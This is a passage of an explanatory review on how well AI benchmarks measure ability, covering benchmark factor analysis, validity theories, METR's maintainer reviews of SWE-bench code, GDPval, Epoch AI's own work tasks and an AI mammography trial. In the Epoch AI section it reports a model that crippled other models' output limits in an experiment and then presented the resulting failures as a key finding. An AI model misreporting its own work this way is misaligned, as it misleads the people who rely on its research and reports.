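Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu checked in two ways whether they measure anything distinct. The structural check tested whether they form a factor of their own. Zhu decided in advance to keep a factor only if it was stronger than one that random data of the same size would produce. Only the general factor met this standard, so the work benchmarks failed the structural check.

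Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a prediction from three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically significant, so the benchmarks contain information that a single index misses. But the gain was similar for the eight non-work benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of a special ability for work. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, although these methods were less accurate overall.

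Both results can be true, because a structural check on 96 configurations detects only a strong second factor, while a predictive check can detect a small one. The rule for counting factors affects other studies too. Zhu cites one that found three factors and another that found eight, but the two used different models and tests as well as different rules.

Buyers have less reason to rely on a single index than they might infer from the 77%. The index partly reflects newer models beating older ones, and a buyer usually chooses among models of about the same age. A strong general factor also would not make the tests interchangeable, because it describes only the models built so far. A developer who trained a model mainly on maths could raise its maths scores and little else. The opposite results on refusal and over-refusal also rule out a single ability that improves every score.

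### Can any test stand for general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to researchers treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI. They argue that a benchmark can represent only a well-specified task. A test has content validity if its tasks represent the ability it is meant to measure. Checking this requires knowing what the ability includes, and nobody can list everything that a general system might have to do. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the test still covers only what its makers chose to include.

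*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, since a model can often use a shortcut. It also argues that benchmarks can't test for new insights because their questions have known answers. This is no longer true of every benchmark, since Epoch AI's consists of open conjectures. The paper accepts benchmarks when the task is itself the goal, as in reading medical images.

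Chollet (2019) still supports broad tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he wants tests on which developers can't get a high score just by using unlimited training data. He also wants test makers to measure how closely success on the test correlates with success on a range of real tasks. Such a correlation would support a broad claim, but only for the range of real tasks that researchers had tried.

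*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) examines the conclusions drawn from benchmark scores rather than the tests themselves. It argues that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that broader conclusions need more assumptions. It applies this argument to the image benchmark ImageNet.

| Claim about a model's error rate | What else has to be true |
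|---|---|
| It would be similar on new images from the same source | The test images are numerous, a random sample and independent of the model |
| It would be similar on other image benchmarks | Performance is stable across datasets and scoring rules |
| It reflects skill at classifying images in general | The task, the categories and the metric capture what that skill involves |

The evidence for the later rows is mixed. About 20% of ImageNet images have several plausible labels, but the benchmark accepts only one. To compensate, the ImageNet competition allowed five guesses per image. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks, although four of its guesses are absurd. Error rates changed a lot between sets of images, but the ranking of models stayed much the same. The ranking also stayed much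 the same when models were tested on new reading questions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore defend a narrower claim, that a model with a higher ImageNet score will probably also do better than its rivals on other image benchmarks. They give up the claim about absolute skill, and so concede much of what Raji and colleagues argue. The two sides still disagree about whether there could ever be enough support for a claim about general ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka allow that there could, but only with a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities.

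### Defining an ability by its relations to others

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that before anyone writes a test, there should be a theory of how abilities relate to each other and to observable tasks, called a nomological network. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning consists of narrower skills such as continuing number sequences and solving logical syllogisms. The network also predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

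Evaluators would build and check tests of the narrow skills, combine the results into a reasoning score, and compare that score's correlations with those predicted by the theory of human abilities. The theory predicts that broad abilities correlate, so the agreement between reasoning and knowledge tests in Desai and colleagues' results would be a failure only if it were stronger than the theory allows.

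When predictions and results conflict, the correlations don't show which is wrong. For example, some studies suggest that language models reason very well but have poor working memory. The tests may be bad, or these abilities may not go together in a machine as they do in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. A human theory is the starting point because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they do when it describes a person.

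### Saying how an ability produces answers

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, start from a different question, which is how an ability turns into right and wrong answers. They point out that even a plain average rests on a theory, because it treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which is common in school testing, takes difficulty into account. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

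1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. A model that gets 73% of questions right when b is 0 has an ability of about 1. If it gets 73% right when b is 2, its ability is about 3. An average would treat the two results as equal.

Jo and Wilson tried several such theories on seven open models and eight language tasks. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. They also tried theories in which each task requires certain skills. One of these left out world knowledge, so a model that did badly at recommending films got a low score for social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge to the theory, a lack of it accounted for much of the poor performance, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers had not changed.

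Jo and Wilson suggest that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" with every result. It would state what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which conditions (such as the wording of questions) the evaluator varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory. They accept that a quick average is good enough for choosing between two versions of a model, but argue that other people often reuse the number for larger claims, and the hidden assumptions then matter.

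The experiment shows that the choice of theory changes the result, but it wasn't designed to find out which theory is right. A network of abilities is easier to refute, because it predicts correlations that may fail to appear. An evaluator could use a theory of capability to turn answers into scores and a network to predict how the scores should correlate. That requires results from many tests on the same models and the models' answers to individual questions. Desai and colleagues have published both for their 53 models.

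## Comparing test scores with results in real work

Evaluators who doubt what a benchmark measures can give a system real work and ask whether the people who need the result would accept it. This requires less inference than a benchmark score does, because the task is part of what the system is meant to do. But it takes skilled people's time, and they may disagree about what is acceptable.

### Code that passes its tests

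In software, evaluators can compare test scores with real-world results directly, because they can judge the same code both ways. Coding benchmarks usually run automatic tests written by the programmers who first solved the problem. In an open-source project, however, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, must approve a change before it becomes part of the code. Maintainers also care whether others will be able to read and extend the code.

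METR's *Research Update* (2025) applied both standards to 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Eleven had failed the tests. The other four had passed, but all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly do what the task asked.

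Code that a maintainer would reject can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is rough because it is based on four submissions and comes from METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than much other software.

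In the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four actual maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) written by five models. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

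The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them were already part of the software. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks, but the figure also reflects how much such decisions vary. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

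Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than with automatic tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concedes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes, in which case 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller.

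The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed change for only one of those problems. A developer can therefore rely on a failed test much more than on a passed one.

The two studies differ too much to show whether agents improved between them. The human solutions in the benchmark changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study, and METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Within the second study, scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores on the tests. One would expect this if developers were optimising for tests, but the evidence is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, and the uncertainty was far larger than the difference.

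Human contributors normally revise their code after a review, but the agents had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and current models may do better.

A developer who uses AI to save time wants to finish sooner, as well as have the code accepted. The tasks in the first study came from METR's randomised trial, which found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. Yet the best models of that time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

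### GDPval and the choice between two pieces of work

Most work has no automatic tests. For GDPval, released in 2025, OpenAI asked experts to compare a model's work with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose the tasks. It took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and find the relevant WHO standards online.

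Experts see the two pieces of work without knowing which is the model's, and choose the better one or declare a tie. These were the leading results in February 2026:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Wins and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort setting | 50% | 21% | 71% |

GPT-5.2 Pro leads by 10 points if only wins count and by 3 if ties count too. Both models are now several versions old, so the best score has probably risen.

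The score compares a model's work with a professional's, so a score of 74% does not mean that a client could have used 74% of the work. A report with a serious mistake can beat a careless professional's, and a report that is good enough can lose to an excellent one. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about whether the experts judge the work as a paying customer would or partly by its appearance. If appearance counts, developers can raise the score with better formatting.

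The company Artificial Analysis runs a cheaper version in which Gemini 3 Pro compares models' work on the 220 public tasks. This version ranks the models against each other but leaves out the professionals' work, so it can't show whether any model matches a professional.

GDPval tasks also leave out much of an ordinary job. The model receives all the necessary files and one set of instructions, and hands in its work once. It doesn't have to find out what a vague client wants, respond to feedback, ignore irrelevant files or know the company's policies. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people in these occupations will delegate more work to AI and do more checking, not that AI can replace them.

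About 5% of the tasks are also written from a point in time that has now passed, such as a request to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can look up what happened, which the professional could not.

The Remote Labor Index, another benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and that took an average of 29 hours each. The top score in February 2026 was 4%. The projects are longer than GDPval's and also differ in kind, because the makers chose only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, which favours video, design and 3D modelling. Models also had to work without some standard programs, such as Photoshop. Neither 74% nor 4% is therefore an estimate of the share of all computer work that AI can do.

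### Epoch AI's own tasks

An employer can test models on its own work and hold them to its own standard. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher at Epoch AI tried this with his own job, and the models failed every task. His colleagues then extended the idea to other parts of the organisation.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October edition, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders checked the work against a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

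In that edition, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models, including both successors. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

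A model can have a high average score and still complete no task, because a single serious fault is enough for an employer to send work back. If every task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will average 82% but meet all ten on only about one task in seven. In practice some requirements are harder than others, and a model that always misses the hardest one never completes a task.

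The hardest requirements often involve judgement. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in October. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, models doing research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved the problem. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not of an employee, at analysing a data centre.

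This is strong evidence for a decision at Epoch AI, whose staff know what they would accept. It is weaker evidence for wider conclusions, partly because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have learned to do. For example, it dropped a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. No model met the standard on any task partly because of how the tasks were selected, as with tests built from examples that current systems fail.

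Eleven tasks is also a small sample. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a 17-point lead is convincing. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the margin of error is about 20 points, and the same lead could be due to the choice of tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a larger benchmark published in the same month. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis developed with 14 specialist companies. They object to choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are spread unevenly across the economy. GDPx instead covers eleven fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and leaves out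 government and real estate.

Both rankings can be accurate for their own tasks. Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, for example, so a software company could choose the wrong model by following their overall ranking. It would learn more by testing models on even a dozen of its own tasks, provided it graded the results without knowing which model produced them.

### A screening trial with 106,000 women

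In medicine, researchers can sometimes follow patients to see what happens to them. Gommers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI read the breast scans of one group, and two radiologists without AI read those of the other. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, without causing more false alarms in the AI group.

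Some of the cancers that screening finds might never have caused harm, so the number found is an imperfect measure of success. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include cancers that the screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If the group without AI had 100 interval cancers, a rate of 73.8% means that screening found about 282. The AI group would then have had 88 interval cancers and about 363 found at screening. So radiologists with AI found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other 69 or so might have appeared later, in which case finding them early may still help, while some might never have appeared.

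With the same round numbers, the difference of 12 is not statistically significant because chance alone typically changes the difference between two such counts by about √(100 + 88), or 14. A trial would need about ten times as many women, roughly a million, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. Counts of 100 and 88 would still make it unlikely that AI had increased interval cancers by more than about 17%. That may be enough for a screening programme mainly meant to save radiologists' time, since AI cut their reading workload by 44% in earlier results from the trial.

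The trial began enrolling women in 2021, and these results appeared in January 2026. Interval cancers are themselves a proxy for serious illness and death, which would take even longer to count.

### What each design gives up

| Criterion | Cases | Cost and delay | Consistency of judgement | What it gives up most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of code | 500 problems | Cheap and quick to rerun | The rule stays the same | Breadth: ignores whether others can maintain the code |
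| Maintainers' review | 296 AI changes | Skilled reviewers paid by the hour | 68% of merged human changes accepted again | Measurability: decisions vary and take time |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks | Experts write and judge tasks of about seven hours | At least two judges per comparison in the original study | Breadth: no feedback or wider context |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | 11 in October | Staff grade by hand | One organisation's standard | Robustness: other tasks may give another ranking |
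| Mammography trial | About 106,000 women | Nearly five years | Counts diagnoses, not preferences | Measurability: needs many people and years of waiting |

Automatic tests also lose some robustness because developers can train models on them. The outcome in the mammography trial is much harder to game, but the result applies to one version of the AI, used in one country and compared with having two radiologists read each scan. A programme in which one radiologist reads each scan would have a different baseline.

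Delay matters more when developers replace systems quickly. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.1 for its October edition and Fable 5.2 for its November edition. If a trial of either model took five years, the results would describe a system that few people still used. Even METR's review by maintainers came out about half a year after the newest model it covered.

Evaluators can reuse the results of an expensive trial to test later versions of an AI more cheaply. Once researchers know which women in a screening trial later developed cancer, they can run a new version of the AI on the stored scans and count how many of those cancers it flags. This needs no new patients and no waiting. But it can't show whether radiologists would act on the new version's warnings, so a version that behaves very differently would still need a new trial.
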